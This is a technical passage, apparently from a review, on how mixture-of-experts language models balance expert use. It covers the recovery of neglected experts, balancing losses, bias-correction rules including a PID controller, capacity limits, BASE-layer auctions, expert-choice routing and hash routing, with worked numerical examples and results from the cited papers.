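T = (1/Δ) ∫ dp / [2p²(1 − p)²].

For a very small starting share a, this time is roughly 1/(2aΔ), so an expert with a tenth of the share needs about ten times as long. Under the replicator equation, the time grows only with the logarithm of 1/a. The table gives the time to reach a share of 5 percent with a constant advantage of Δ = 1.

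| Starting share | Gradient descent on scores | Replicator equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42 | 1.7 |
| 0.1% | 494 | 4.0 |
| 0.01% | 4,996 | 6.3 |

With plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001, one unit of time is 1,000 training steps. An expert that starts at 0.1 percent needs 494 units to reach 5 percent, but only 12 more to reach 50 percent.

With three or more experts, a neglected expert's share also depends on the differences among its rivals. In the earlier three-expert example, the third expert was exactly average but gained share because the first was losing ground to the second. This growth is proportional to the share, which for a tiny share is much faster than growth proportional to its square. But it lasts only until the second expert overtakes the first, after which the same effect reduces the third expert's share. A neglected expert therefore gains this way mainly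 while one rival is overtaking another.

The optimiser can also speed up recovery. AdamW divides each gradient by its own typical size, so a small but steady gradient can still produce a full-sized update. Regrowth may then be closer to the replicator's pace than to the times in the middle column. This scaling fails when the gradient is small compared with the constant AdamW adds to the divisor, as in the lower layers that Jin and colleagues studied, and it cannot help an expert whose gradient is exactly zero.

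Xu and colleagues proved that every expert keeps a positive share, but the minimum their proof guarantees can be too small to be useful. In the earlier example, two experts with shares of 0.6 and 0.4 both output 1 when the target is 3. If the experts learn as fast as the router, solving the equations numerically gives the second expert a final share of about 26 percent. Its guaranteed minimum is about 10⁻¹⁹, which is far too small to recover from in any realistic training run.

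### Recovery in trained networks

In a language model, an expert's share differs from token to token, so an expert with a low average share can still be in a good position to recover. Suppose two experts each average 1 percent, but one has 1 percent on every token while the other has 50 percent on one token in fifty and almost nothing elsewhere. If both have the same advantage on every token, the two-expert rule makes the second expert's average share grow about 13 times as fast at first. Top-k routing widens the difference because it may never select the first expert, while the second has a good chance of being selected for some tokens.

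Xu and colleagues tested whether this kind of local advantage helps an expert recover. They used a six-layer transformer with eight experts per layer and two active per token, trained on news text without a balancing loss. In each middle layer, they suppressed one expert until its average share was between 0.5 and 4 percent, then measured how many steps it took to return to 5 percent. The average was 796 steps, with runs that had not recovered after 1,024 steps counted as 1,024.

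They then repeated the training from the same starting points, but for the category of news on which the suppressed expert had its highest share, they gave that expert and a leading rival the same router gradient, the average of the two. This removed any signal from that category about which of the two suited it better. Recovery took 44 steps longer on average. With capacity limits, which cap the number of tokens an expert may process, the delay was 59 steps over a baseline of 811. Both delays were clearly above zero across random seeds, so the signal from that category does help recovery. But the delays were only 6 or 7 percent of the recovery time, which suggests that most of the recovery came from other sources, such as the remaining categories and changes in the token vectors.

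An expert that top-k routing excludes from every token is worse off because, in layers like the four-expert example, its scores get no gradient from the task loss. They can change only indirectly, for instance when the token vectors or other experts' weights change. A balancing loss can supply a gradient, but Hou and Yurtsever show that the usual version's gradient on each score is proportional to the expert's routing share, so it is also weak when the share is tiny. In *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Routing in Visual Diffusion Transformers* (2026), Sha reports an extreme case from image-generating models. In layers where the softmax had already given almost all the weight to a few experts, making the balancing loss eight times as strong changed the distribution of tokens by less than 0.05 percent.

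Expert biases avoid this problem because they do not pass through the softmax. A bias that keeps rising while an expert is underused will eventually close any gap in the scores. If a dead expert is 0.3 short of selection and its bias grows by 0.001 per step, it returns within 300 steps, provided the gap does not widen. But in the design that Hou and Yurtsever describe, the bias affects which experts the router selects, not their weights in the output. The returning expert still has a small weight, so at first it contributes little to the output and receives a weak training signal.

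The most direct claim that dead experts can recover comes from Zhang (2026), in *E = T · H/(O+B)*, and it needs careful reading. Zhang trained a small image classifier with 16 experts on TinyImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes, and counted an expert as dead if it handled less than 1 percent of the test images. With a balancing loss active throughout, the count fell from 12 at epoch 10 to 4 at epoch 80 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Without the loss, Zhang reports, the count stayed at 12 for 80 epochs.

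The fall from 12 dead experts to 4 probably overstates how many recovered. Zhang's standard procedure assigns images to experts at random for the first 15 epochs, so the experts counted as dead at epoch 10 would still have been trained. From epoch 20, the number of dead experts fell from 8 to 4. The tables are also inconsistent, because the row for epoch 10 lists 12 dead and 12 active experts in a layer of 16.

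The paper's own data contradict its broader claim. The E of its title combines four training settings, and Zhang states that a value of at least 0.5 guarantees no dead experts. But the TinyImageNet run, with E = 0.545, had four dead experts at epoch 80, and a run with E = 1.0 had seven at epoch 40. The formula also has B, the strength of the balancing loss, in its denominator, so stronger balancing lowers E, even though Zhang identifies the balancing loss as the one essential cause of revival. The data support a more modest result, that some experts in a tiny model lost nearly all their inputs and regained them under steady pressure towards equal use.

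At larger scale, preventing collapse has worked better than reversing it. Jin and colleagues found that the first few thousand training steps can determine which layers' experts become useful. After that, later layers no longer depend on the neglected experts, whose training signal fades, and recovery becomes difficult. They therefore added a temporary extra loss for predicting the next token from the first mixture layer's output. Later layers could not reduce this loss. In a 180-billion-parameter model, they applied it for 4,000 of 135,000 steps. The experts' weights did not collapse, the loads became more even, and scores on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two broad tests of knowledge and reasoning, rose by 2.8 and 4.8 points.

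## How do penalties and bias corrections hold back the busiest experts?

Developers also restrain the busiest experts throughout training, usually with a balancing loss or expert biases. A balancing loss makes gradient descent lower the scores of busy experts, whereas a bias changes only which experts are selected. Both methods respond to load, so they hold back whichever expert is busiest.

### The two penalties of 2017

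Shazeer and colleagues defined an expert's importance as the sum of its output weights over a batch. Their importance loss is the square of the coefficient of variation of these sums, multiplied by a constant that sets the loss's strength. Each token's weights add up to one, so the total importance is fixed, and the loss pushes each expert toward the mean in proportion to its distance from it. An expert at three times the mean is pushed twice as hard as one at two times the mean.

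Experts with equal importance can still have unequal loads. If one expert processes two tokens with a weight of 0.9 each and another processes six with a weight of 0.3 each, both have an importance of 1.8, but the second processes three times as many tokens. Shazeer and colleagues therefore added a load loss, which penalises differences in the number of tokens each expert receives.

A count of tokens is difficult to penalise because it changes in jumps. A slight change in a score usually leaves the count as it was, so the count has no useful gradient. Shazeer and colleagues solved this with random noise. Their router adds noise to every score before selection, which makes it possible to ask how likely expert i would be to reach the top k if its own noise were drawn again:

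P(x, i) = Φ((sᵢ − tᵢ)/σᵢ).

Here sᵢ is the expert's score without noise, tᵢ is the kth highest noisy score among the other experts, σᵢ is the typical size of the noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose an expert scores 1.0, needs 1.5 to be selected, and has noise of size 0.5. Its probability of being selected is 0.16, which rises to 0.21 if its score rises to 1.1. The sum of these probabilities over a batch is a smooth estimate of the expert's load. The load loss is the squared coefficient of variation of these estimates across experts, again multiplied by a constant. An expert that narrowly misses selection therefore gets a gradient from this loss but none from the task loss.

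Each penalty mainly evened out the quantity it targeted. With the importance loss alone, the coefficient of variation was 0.06 for importance and 0.17 for load. With the load loss alone, it was 0.22 for importance and 0.04 for load. Perplexity was almost the same either way, so the reason to use both penalties was their effect on the hardware rather than on the model's predictions.

### The Switch Transformer loss

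Fedus and Zoph (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, replaced the two penalties with a single one that needs no noise:

L = α N Σ fᵢPᵢ.

In this formula, fᵢ is expert i's load as a fraction of all the places in the batch, Pᵢ is its routing share averaged over the batch, and α sets the penalty's strength. When loads and shares are equal across experts, N Σ fᵢPᵢ is 1.

The gradient flows only through Pᵢ, which comes from the softmax and changes smoothly with the scores. The load fᵢ is a count, so training treats it as a constant. The loss therefore penalizes each expert's routing share, Pᵢ, in proportion to its load.

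Take four experts with loads of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and let α be 0.01. If each expert's routing share equals its load on every token, N Σ fᵢPᵢ is 4 × (0.49 + 0.03) = 2.08. Raising an expert's score on all tokens together changes the loss at a rate of

αN Pₖ(fₖ − Σ fᵢPᵢ).

The gradient is 0.04 × 0.7 × (0.7 − 0.52) = +0.0050 for the leader and 0.04 × 0.1 × (0.1 − 0.52) = −0.0017 for each of the others. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the leader's score falls and the others' scores rise.

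The loss can be close to its balanced value while its gradient still corrects an imbalance. Top-k routing depends only on the order of the scores, so an expert with a tiny lead on most tokens can have a load of 0.7 even though all the average shares are close to 0.25. The term N Σ fᵢPᵢ is then about 1, as under perfect balance, but the gradients are about +0.0045 for the leader and −0.0015 for each of the others, nearly as large as before.

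The value can drop below 1. Suppose expert 1 wins 70 percent of tokens narrowly, with a share of 0.28 against 0.24 for each of its three rivals, and each rival wins 10 percent decisively, with a share of 0.97. Expert 1 then has the highest load but the lowest average share, and N Σ fᵢPᵢ is 0.88. This is a small-scale version of the "token gerrymandering" that Tao and colleagues observed.

A balancing loss also leaves some imbalance in place. Its gradient has the same form as the router's rule under squared error, dsᵢ/dt = pᵢ(c̄ − cᵢ), so it in effect adds αNfᵢ to the cost of expert i. The scores of two experts stop moving relative to each other when the leader's advantage on the task equals αN times the difference in their loads. With αN = 0.04, an expert whose cost stays 0.01 below a rival's keeps a load 0.25 higher. Doubling α only halves this difference. Hou and Yurtsever reach the same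 conclusion for balancing losses in general, with a remaining imbalance proportional to 1/α.

Because of the factor Pₖ, the push disappears when a share is exactly zero, which some alternatives to softmax allow. Brogueira, Treviso and Couceiro (2026), in *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, trained language models with several such functions. In their 300-million-parameter model, the coefficient of variation of the loads was 0.43 with one called sparsemax and 0.40 with softmax. They then computed the penalty from softmax shares, which gave every expert a gradient again, but the loads under sparsemax became less even, with the coefficient rising to 0.64.

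Some models add another penalty on the scores, the router z-loss, which Li traces to a model called ST-MoE. Li stresses that it keeps the scores numerically small and does not control how evenly the router uses the experts. The penalty for each token is the square of the logarithm of Σ exp(sᵢ). The scores 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0 from the earlier example give a penalty of about 6.2. Subtracting 2.5 from all four reduces the penalty almost to zero without changing any routing share, so a layer can send all its tokens to the same few experts and still have almost no z-loss.

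### Handicapping the frequent winners

Correcting the selection directly is an older idea than modern mixture-of-experts models. In competitive learning, a family of methods from the 1970s and 1980s, each unit of a network holds a vector. The unit closest to an input wins it and moves towards it, while the others stay where they are. A unit that starts near the data can win nearly every input. In 1988 Duane DeSieno proposed giving the units a "conscience". Each unit keeps a running average of how often it wins, and a unit that wins more than its fair share has a handicap added to its distance in later contests, in proportion to the excess. With four units, the fair share is 25 percent, so a unit that wins 70 percent of inputs gets three times the handicap of one that wins 40 percent.

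Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, apply a similar correction to language models. Their router selects the k experts with the highest values of sᵢ + bᵢ, where sᵢ is the expert's score after a sigmoid or softmax and bᵢ is its bias. All biases start at zero. After each batch, the rule

bᵢ ← bᵢ + u · sign(mean load − loadᵢ)

raises the bias of every expert below the mean load by u and lowers the bias of every expert above it by u. The size of the excess makes no difference.

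With u = 0.001, the gap between an overused expert and an underused one changes by 0.002 per step, because one bias falls while the other rises. If the overused expert scores 0.04 higher on some token, the two are tied after 20 steps. Tokens with a smaller gap switch sooner, so the load moves gradually.

The bias affects which experts run but not how much they contribute to the output. In the earlier example, top-2 routing sends a token with routing shares of 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03 to experts 1 and 2. If expert 2 has been overused and expert 3 underused for 50 steps, their biases are −0.05 and +0.05, and we can take the other two to be zero. The adjusted scores of experts 2 and 3 are then 0.17 and 0.19, so expert 3 replaces expert 2. The layer still computes the output weights from the original shares of 0.61 and 0.14, which become 0.81 and 0.19 after rescaling. The biases get no gradient,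 so the balancing rule adds nothing to the gradient that trains the router.

The rule uses loads from the previous batch because a language model's prediction must not depend on later tokens. If the biases depended on the loads of the text the model was processing, the choice of experts for an early token could carry information about the tokens after it.

Wang and colleagues tested the rule on models with one and three billion parameters, 64 routed experts per layer and six active per token. Measured over the whole validation set, the busiest expert carried 1.04 times the mean load in both models. With a balancing loss at α = 0.001, it carried 1.72 and 1.52 times the mean, and perplexity was slightly higher. A tenfold smaller u balanced the loads too slowly early in training, and a tenfold larger one made the biases fluctuate later on. Steps proportional to the excess improved balance slightly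 but not perplexity, so the researchers kept the sign. (With softmax scores they used the proportional version, because the gap between two experts then also depends on everyone else's score.)

### Biases as prices

Han and Zhong (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, explain the rule as an approximate solution to an assignment problem, in which each of T tokens must go to k of the N experts so that every expert gets exactly kT/N tokens and the total score of the assignments is as high as possible. They report that DeepSeek, the Chinese company where several of the method's developers worked, used the method to train its V3 and V4 models.

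Problems of this kind have a dual form in which each expert has a price, known to economists as a shadow price and to optimisation theorists as a dual variable. A negative bias acts as a price and a positive one as a subsidy. With the right biases added to the scores, each token can choose its k highest-scoring experts, and, apart from ties, the result is the best balanced assignment. Solving for these biases exactly in every layer and every batch would take too long, so the rule of Wang and colleagues adjusts them by one small step per batch.

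Han and Zhong first analyse the rule with the scores held fixed. Tokens then move only from a more heavily loaded group of experts to a less loaded one, so an expert above its target never gains tokens and one below never loses any. If u is small enough, every load eventually comes within N − 1 tokens of the target and stays there. In their experiments, with 64 experts, six active per token and 262,144 tokens per batch, the target is 24,576 tokens and this limit is 63 tokens, about a quarter of one percent of the target.

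In practice, u is much too large for this guarantee. For any pair of experts, each token has a gap between its two scores, and the proof requires u to be less than half the smallest difference between any two tokens' gaps. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the gaps of 262,144 tokens all lie between −1 and 1, and at least two of them must be within 0.000008 of each other. So u must be below 0.000004, over 250 times smaller than the usual 0.001. With u that small, closing a gap of 0.04 would take more than 5,000 steps.

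Han and Zhong also show that, when scores vary randomly from batch to batch, the total shortfall relative to the best fixed set of biases grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. This result assumes that each expert's scores are drawn independently for each token from a distribution that never changes. It also applies to a different rule, in which the change in bias at step n is proportional to the excess load divided by n. These shrinking changes suit a fixed target but would adjust the biases slowly if the data changed late in training.

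Han and Zhong's experiments qualify the advantage that Wang and colleagues found for bias corrections over balancing losses. They trained 216 one-billion-parameter models with different settings and kept the one with the lowest validation loss for each method. The best balancing loss had α = 1, a thousand times the strength that Wang and colleagues used. It spread load slightly more evenly than the sign rule, with an average deviation of 0.074 compared with 0.089, but its validation loss was higher. A strong enough balancing loss can thus match a bias rule for evenness, and which method is better depends on how much interference with the task developers accept.

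### Corrections that can settle

Under the sign rule, a bias moves by the full u even when its expert is only one token away from the mean. If the ideal bias is 0.0304 and u is 0.001, the bias keeps jumping between values such as 0.030 and 0.031. Sirovatka and colleagues suspected that this movement contributed to the router instability in their first runs of Trinity Large. They point out that the combined movement grows with the number of experts. When every bias in a layer moves by u, the vector of biases changes by a length of 16u with 256 experts, compared with 8u with 64.

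Their replacement first measures each expert's shortfall relative to the mean load n̄,

vᵢ = (n̄ − nᵢ)/n̄,

and then proposes a bias change of λ tanh(κvᵢ), with λ = 0.0005 and κ = 2. The hyperbolic tangent is nearly proportional to its input when the input is small and levels off at 1 or −1 when it is large. An expert 5 percent above the mean moves by about a tenth of the full step, and one at four times the mean moves by practically the whole step. As an expert approaches the mean, its correction fades to zero.

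The limit at the top also matters, because an expert can fall at most 100 percent below the mean, but in Trinity Large it could exceed the mean by up to 6,300 percent. If steps were strictly proportional to the distance from the mean, downward steps could be 63 times as large as upward ones. When Sirovatka and colleagues tried such an update in preliminary tests, it reduced imbalance quickly at first but caused instability later in training.

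They also subtract the average change from every expert's change, which keeps the biases centred on zero. Without this step, the sign rule adds 2u to the total of the biases each time it updates a layer with one overused and three underused experts. This drift does not affect selection, because the router only compares experts with one another, but the biases can grow without limit. Finally, they add momentum, making each change half the previous change plus half the new proposal. A persistent imbalance soon receives the full correction, while random fluctuations in opposite directions largely cancel out.

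Trinity Large finished training without a sudden spike in its loss, but this is weak evidence for the explanation. Sirovatka and colleagues describe the new rule as one method of stabilising the run, and they also used a balancing loss within each sequence of text. Their two smaller models kept the sign rule, with centring, and also finished without spikes. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026), which describes a project on brain scans, independently supports replacing the sign rule. It reports that the rule did not keep the loads balanced during training. The project also switched to steps proportional to the error, centred the biases, and set a hard limit on the size of each bias.

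### Balancing as feedback control

Hou and Yurtsever treat the problem as one of control engineering, like holding a room at a set temperature. The error eᵢ is expert i's shortfall relative to the mean load, the same quantity as vᵢ above. A PID controller, the standard design in industry, computes the correction from three terms:

bᵢ(t) = K_P eᵢ(t) + K_I Σ eᵢ(τ) + K_D [eᵢ(t) − eᵢ(t − 1)],

where the sum runs over all steps τ up to t. The proportional term responds to the present error, the integral term to the total of all past errors, and the derivative term to the latest change. The constants K set their strengths.

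The proportional, integral and derivative terms affect a dead expert differently. Its error is 1 at every step. Suppose its score is 0.05 too low for selection. A proportional term with K_P = 0.01 raises the score by a constant 0.01, so the expert stays dead. An integral term with K_I = 0.0001 grows by 0.0001 each step and closes the gap in 500 steps. The derivative term adds nothing because the error does not change.

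On this analysis, a balancing loss leaves some imbalance behind because it behaves like a proportional controller, which pushes only while there is an error. DeSieno's conscience is also close to proportional, since the handicap depends on a running average of wins and fades once the excess is gone. Wang and colleagues' rule is an integral controller that adds up only the signs of the errors. Hou and Yurtsever propose adding up the errors themselves.

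The size of the error matters because loads fluctuate even when the router does not change. In one of their models, a typical expert's load varied by about 300 tokens around a mean of 4,096, five times as much as independent random choices would produce. Most of the variation came from the content of the batches. An expert whose load is 7 percent above the mean for one step gets a full-sized correction under the sign rule, but only 7 percent of K_I under their rule. Opposite fluctuations then cancel in the sum.

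They tested the proportional, integral and derivative terms separately in a 64-expert model, with the same mid-training switch to code as in their unbalanced runs. Without balancing, the busiest expert's load was 7.1 times the mean. The best derivative controller reduced it to 6.5 times, the best proportional controller to 3.9 times, and the integral controller to 1.4 times. Adding a proportional or derivative term to the integral one made balance worse in all seven combinations they tried.

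They also compared the integral controller with existing methods at all three model sizes. The table gives the busiest expert's load relative to the mean over the last 2,000 steps. Each range covers three data mixtures before the switch, with six random seeds each.

| Experts per layer (selected per token) | Balancing loss, α = 0.01 | Sign rule, u = 0.001 | Integral controller |
|---|---|---|---|
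| 16 (2) | 1.80–1.90 | 1.33–1.40 | 1.30–1.36 |
| 32 (4) | 2.02–2.23 | 1.48–1.65 | 1.35–1.37 |
| 64 (8) | 2.27–2.50 | 1.80–2.20 | 1.40–1.47 |

The integral controller kept the experts most evenly balanced in every setting, and its lead over the sign rule grew with the number of experts. Tuning may account for part of this lead, because Hou and Yurtsever chose K_I separately for each number of experts, from 0.001 for 16 down to 0.0001 for 64, but kept u the same throughout. The controller also had a short burst of imbalance right after the switch, because its biases had fitted the old data most closely.

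The advantage was smaller when training of the released OLMoE model continued on code. The busiest expert carried 1.90 times the mean load with the integral controller, 2.01 with the sign rule and 5.43 with the balancing loss at its original strength (α = 0.01). Raising α to 0.4 reduced the busiest expert's load to 1.95 times the mean, and raising it to 4 reduced the load to 1.23, although the model then predicted text less well.

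An integral correction that is too strong can make dominance pass from one expert to another. In these models, an expert that takes every token has an error of −7, so with K_I = 0.1 its bias falls by 0.7 in one step. Softmax scores lie between 0 and 1, so a drop that large is enough to exclude the expert from most or all tokens in the next batch, and another can take its place. Hou and Yurtsever observed this pattern at their largest settings. One expert received every token at each step, but which expert it was kept changing, so none appeared dead when they averaged over 2,000 steps. The sign rule also failed at its largest setting but did less damage to the model's predictions, because its steps cannot grow with the error.

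These results seem to conflict with the late instability that Sirovatka and colleagues saw with proportional steps, but the conditions were very different. In Hou and Yurtsever's models, an expert's load could exceed the mean by at most seven times the mean, compared with 63 times in Trinity Large. They also trained their models from scratch on about one billion tokens, compared with 17 trillion for Trinity Large. Their experiments therefore show that an integral controller adapts well to a change in data, but not that it remains stable through a full-scale training run.

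## How do capacity limits and assignment rules cap an expert's share?

Balancing losses and expert biases change the router's scores or rankings step by step, so an expert can stay overloaded for a while. Hard limits immediately cap how many tokens an expert may receive, however high its scores are.

Eigen and colleagues used a constraint of this kind in their digit classifier. It limited weight rather than tokens, because all the experts ran on every image. They kept a running total of the weight each expert had received. Whenever an expert's total exceeded the average by more than a margin m, they set its weight for the current image to zero and rescaled the other weights to add up to one.

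Suppose there are four experts and m is 10. After 1,000 images, the average total is 250, and no expert can have more than about 261. The weight refused to one expert goes to the others, and leads over the average must cancel out deficits below it, so no expert can have less than about 218 either.

Eigen and colleagues then lifted the constraint and continued training. By the end, the first layer's experts had divided the images by the digit's position, and the second layer's experts had divided them by which digit was shown. The experts that had dominated early did not do so again, which suggests that the constraint mattered most while the experts were still alike.

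### Places and dropped tokens

Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *GShard*, limited the number of tokens instead. Their largest translation model had 600 billion parameters and 2,048 experts per mixture layer, and each expert could process only a set number of tokens per batch. Fedus and Zoph define this capacity limit as

capacity = (tokens in the batch / number of experts) × capacity factor.

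With 1,024 tokens, 8 experts, one expert per token and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert has 128 × 1.25 = 160 places. If the router assigns 400 tokens to the same expert, it processes 160 and has no room for the other 240. In the Switch Transformer, those 240 tokens skip the layer, and their vectors reach the next layer unchanged. The other seven experts receive the remaining 624 tokens. If those are spread evenly, 496 of the layer's 1,280 places stay empty even though almost a quarter of the batch goes unprocessed.

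The number of places was fixed partly because both teams used TPUs, Google's AI chips, whose software needed to know the size of every array before the program ran. A higher capacity factor drops fewer tokens but fills more of the arrays with padding. Fedus and Zoph compared three settings in a model with 128 experts.

| Capacity factor | Loss after 100,000 steps | Examples per second | Hours to reach a loss of 1.50 |
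|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.554 | 860 | 72.8 |
| 1.25 | 1.553 | 910 | 65.0 |
| 1.0 | 1.561 | 1,000 | 62.8 |

The model with the tightest limit made slightly worse predictions after the same number of steps but reached the target loss in the least time. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (Fedus, Dean and Zoph, 2022) describes the same trade-off more generally: a larger capacity factor can improve quality but requires more communication, memory and computation.

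With a balancing loss also in place, the Switch models typically dropped less than 1 percent of tokens. But in *Mixture-of-Experts with Expert Choice Routing*, Zhou, Lei and colleagues observed that some experts exceeded their capacity by 20 to 40 percent when tokens chose the experts. They also warn that a balancing loss doesn't guarantee balance early in training.

Token order largely determines which tokens lose their places. In the published procedures for both models, an expert accepts tokens by position until it is full, so it can reject a late token after accepting an earlier one with a much lower score. GShard, which uses top-2 routing, fills all the first choices before any second choices. To save places, it also limits how often it uses a token's second expert, sending the token there with a probability of twice that expert's rescaled weight. A weight of 0.27, as in the earlier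 four-expert example, gives a probability of 54 percent.

### The preference behind the cap

Unlike a balancing loss or an expert bias, a capacity limit doesn't change the router's scores or their ranking. The router still ranks the same expert first for all 400 tokens, and the limit only determines how many of them that expert processes.

The limit slows the feedback without reversing it. The 240 dropped tokens give neither the expert nor its score any gradient from the task loss. The 160 accepted tokens still give the router a gradient, because Switch multiplies the selected expert's output by its routing share. If the expert's output helps on those tokens, its score rises, and more tokens may select it in the next batch.

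A capacity limit also doesn't directly help neglected experts. Unlike Eigen and colleagues' constraint, it doesn't redistribute the excess, so an expert that no token selects still receives no tokens. In Xu and colleagues' recovery experiment, suppressed experts took about as long to recover with capacity limits as without them.

GShard and Switch therefore also use a balancing loss, and both count every token that selects an expert, including those the capacity limit then rejects. In the example, the busy expert's load in the loss is 400/1,024, or 0.39. Counting only accepted tokens would give 0.16, close to the equal share of 0.125, and the loss would barely respond to the overload.

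Fedus and Zoph also tried sending each dropped token to its second-choice expert, and repeating this until almost every token had a place, but this brought no benefit. They suspect that the network had learned to associate particular tokens with particular experts, so breaking these pairings could harm performance. They did not test this explanation, and there was also little to gain because so few tokens were dropped.

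### Equal loads by matching

Lewis, Bhosale and colleagues (2021), in *BASE Layers*, made the loads equal during training by solving, for every batch, the assignment problem that bias corrections solve only approximately over many steps. They used one expert per token. Take four tokens and two experts with two places each:

| Token | Score for expert 1 | Score for expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
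| B | 4 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 0 |

Every token scores higher with expert 1. Moving B or C to expert 2 loses one point each, while moving A loses four and moving D loses three. The best balanced assignment therefore keeps A and D with expert 1 and moves B and C to expert 2.

Lewis and colleagues find such assignments with an auction. For each expert, the algorithm bids on the two tokens with the highest value, where a token's value is its score minus its current price. Each bid is the token's value minus that of the third-best token. In the first round, expert 1's bids are 2 for A and 1 for B, and expert 2's are 2 for B and 1 for C. The highest bid wins each token and is added to its price. B therefore goes to expert 2, and at the new prices D becomes the best remaining token for expert 1. The auction ends in the second round, when every token has been assigned.

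Experts in a BASE layer still compete over which tokens they receive, but no longer over how many. The scores can still favor expert 1, as they can under a capacity limit, but with the assignment, B and C train expert 2. The layer multiplies an expert's output by a sigmoid of its score, so if expert 2 improves the prediction for B, gradient descent raises expert 2's score for B.

Balancing the assignment at test time would leak information about later tokens, so Lewis and colleagues sent each test token to its highest-scoring expert. The resulting loads were less even than those of first-choice experts in models trained with a balancing loss, but more even than those of second-choice experts in a top-2 model. Training with equal loads had therefore left the preferences reasonably even without a balancing loss.

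Solving the assignment problem and the extra communication both take time. Lewis and colleagues first shuffled tokens between devices, because tokens from the same text are similar, and each device then solved a smaller assignment problem. Their model still processed 545,000 tokens per second, compared with 469,000 for Switch, but it had only one mixture layer, while the Switch model had one in every other layer. After the same training time, their model predicted text better than Switch and about as well as a top-2 model.

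### When experts choose the tokens

Expert-choice routing reverses the usual selection by having experts choose tokens. In Zhou and colleagues' design, each expert takes a fixed number of tokens, those with the highest routing shares for that expert. With 1,024 tokens, 8 experts and an average of two experts per token, each expert takes exactly 256 tokens.

Several experts can take the same token, so one expert's choice no longer shuts out the others. Instead, tokens compete for places with each expert. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) notes that several experts commonly select the same token while other tokens are not selected at all. In one of Zhou and colleagues' models with 64 experts, most tokens went to one or two experts, 23 percent to three or four, and about 3 percent to more than four.

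Experts with equal loads can differ greatly in influence, because the layer multiplies each expert's output by its routing share. If one of eight experts has a share of 0.9 on every token, the other seven still process 256 tokens each, but their average weight is about 0.014, so they contribute little to the output and receive weak gradients.

In Zhou and colleagues' tests, expert choice reached the same perplexity as GShard's top-2 routing in less than half the steps. After further training on 11 language-understanding tasks, a model with 64 experts averaged 84.0 percent with expert choice and 82.2 percent with top-2 routing. Limiting each token to two experts reduced the expert-choice average to 83.2 percent, so part of the gain probably came from giving some tokens more computation than others.

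The main drawback arises in text generation. Suppose an expert has one place for every two tokens and the first token scores 0.6. The first token gets the place only if the second scores lower, so whether the expert processed the first token reveals something about the second, which the model is supposed to predict.

Wang and colleagues calculated how much information this could carry. With N experts and an average of K per token, the assignments in one layer can carry more than

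K log₂((1 − R)/R) bits per token, where R = K/N.

For K = 2 and N = 16, this is 5.6 bits per layer, or about 50 bits over nine layers. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 32,000 takes only 15 bits. The formula gives how much information could leak, not how much of it a trained model uses.

They then tested a two-billion-parameter model for leaks of information from later tokens. When the experts chose from chunks of 512 tokens instead of 2,048 or 8,192, the loss fell abnormally, by about 10 percent. Shuffling the tokens across chunks before the experts chose removed the drop. This is strong evidence that the model was using later tokens, which would not be available when it writes new text.

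Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the leak and suggest placing tokens from the same text in different groups. The leak is not a problem for models that do not generate text from left to right. *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies expert-choice routing to models that refine many tokens of a passage together.

### Routing by a fixed table

*Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models* (Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2021) replaces the router with a table, fixed before training, that assigns each token in the vocabulary to one expert. Training has no routing scores to raise, so experts do not compete for tokens, and an expert that performs well cannot gain more of them.

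The loads can still be unequal because some tokens are much more common than others. Roller and colleagues reduced this imbalance by assigning the most frequent tokens first, each to the expert with the lowest expected load. But a table sends every occurrence of a token to the same expert. If one token makes up 5 percent of the text and there are 64 experts, that token's expert carries at least 3.2 times the mean load.

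On Reddit discussions, fixed tables outperformed Switch's learned routing in a model with one mixture layer of 64 experts. Perplexity was 23.16 with a balanced table, 23.22 with a random one and 23.65 with Switch. With 128 experts, the balanced table's lead over Switch grew from 0.49 to 0.63. Learned routing did better when the model had five mixture layers of 16 experts each, with a perplexity of 23.00 compared with 23.21 for a fixed table. Roller and colleagues suggest that learning where to send tokens matters more when there are few experts to choose from.

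The drawback of a fixed table is that context has no influence on the choice of expert. The word "bank" goes to the same expert whether the text is about rivers or money, although the vector the expert receives reflects the context. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison on the 11 language tasks, a fixed table averaged 81.3 percent, 2.7 points below expert choice.

### Current practice

Most current language models still let each token select its experts. *Route Experts by Sequence, not by Token* (2025) calls this method, top-k routing, the de facto strategy. According to Li's survey, Kimi K2 selects 8 of 384 experts and GPT-OSS-120B selects 4 of 128. Li explains that BASE layers and expert choice did not replace top-k routing because they allocate a whole batch jointly, which is awkward for a model that generates one token at a time.

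Top-k routing works with or without a capacity limit, and the case for dropping tokens has weakened. Block-sparse computation lets experts process different numbers of tokens without dropping any. Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026), in *Slicing and Dicing*, point out that a capacity factor of 2 leaves at least half the places empty and still drops tokens when an expert is assigned more than twice the average number. Across more than 2,000 training runs, with models of up to 6.6 billion parameters, they found that dropless routing gave a small but consistent improvement. The advantage disappeared at 1,024 experts, possibly because fewer tokens overflowed.

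Without a capacity limit, the popular expert in the earlier example would process all 400 of its tokens, 3.1 times the mean load, while other devices waited. Dropless training therefore relies more on balancing losses and expert biases to prevent such an overload.

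## Does a model do better when its experts are used equally?

Developers balance the use of experts to keep all of them trained and to avoid delays from overloaded devices. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls these aims effectiveness and efficiency. Li points out that the two aims differ, because a model may need unevenly specialised experts while the hardware runs fastest with even loads.

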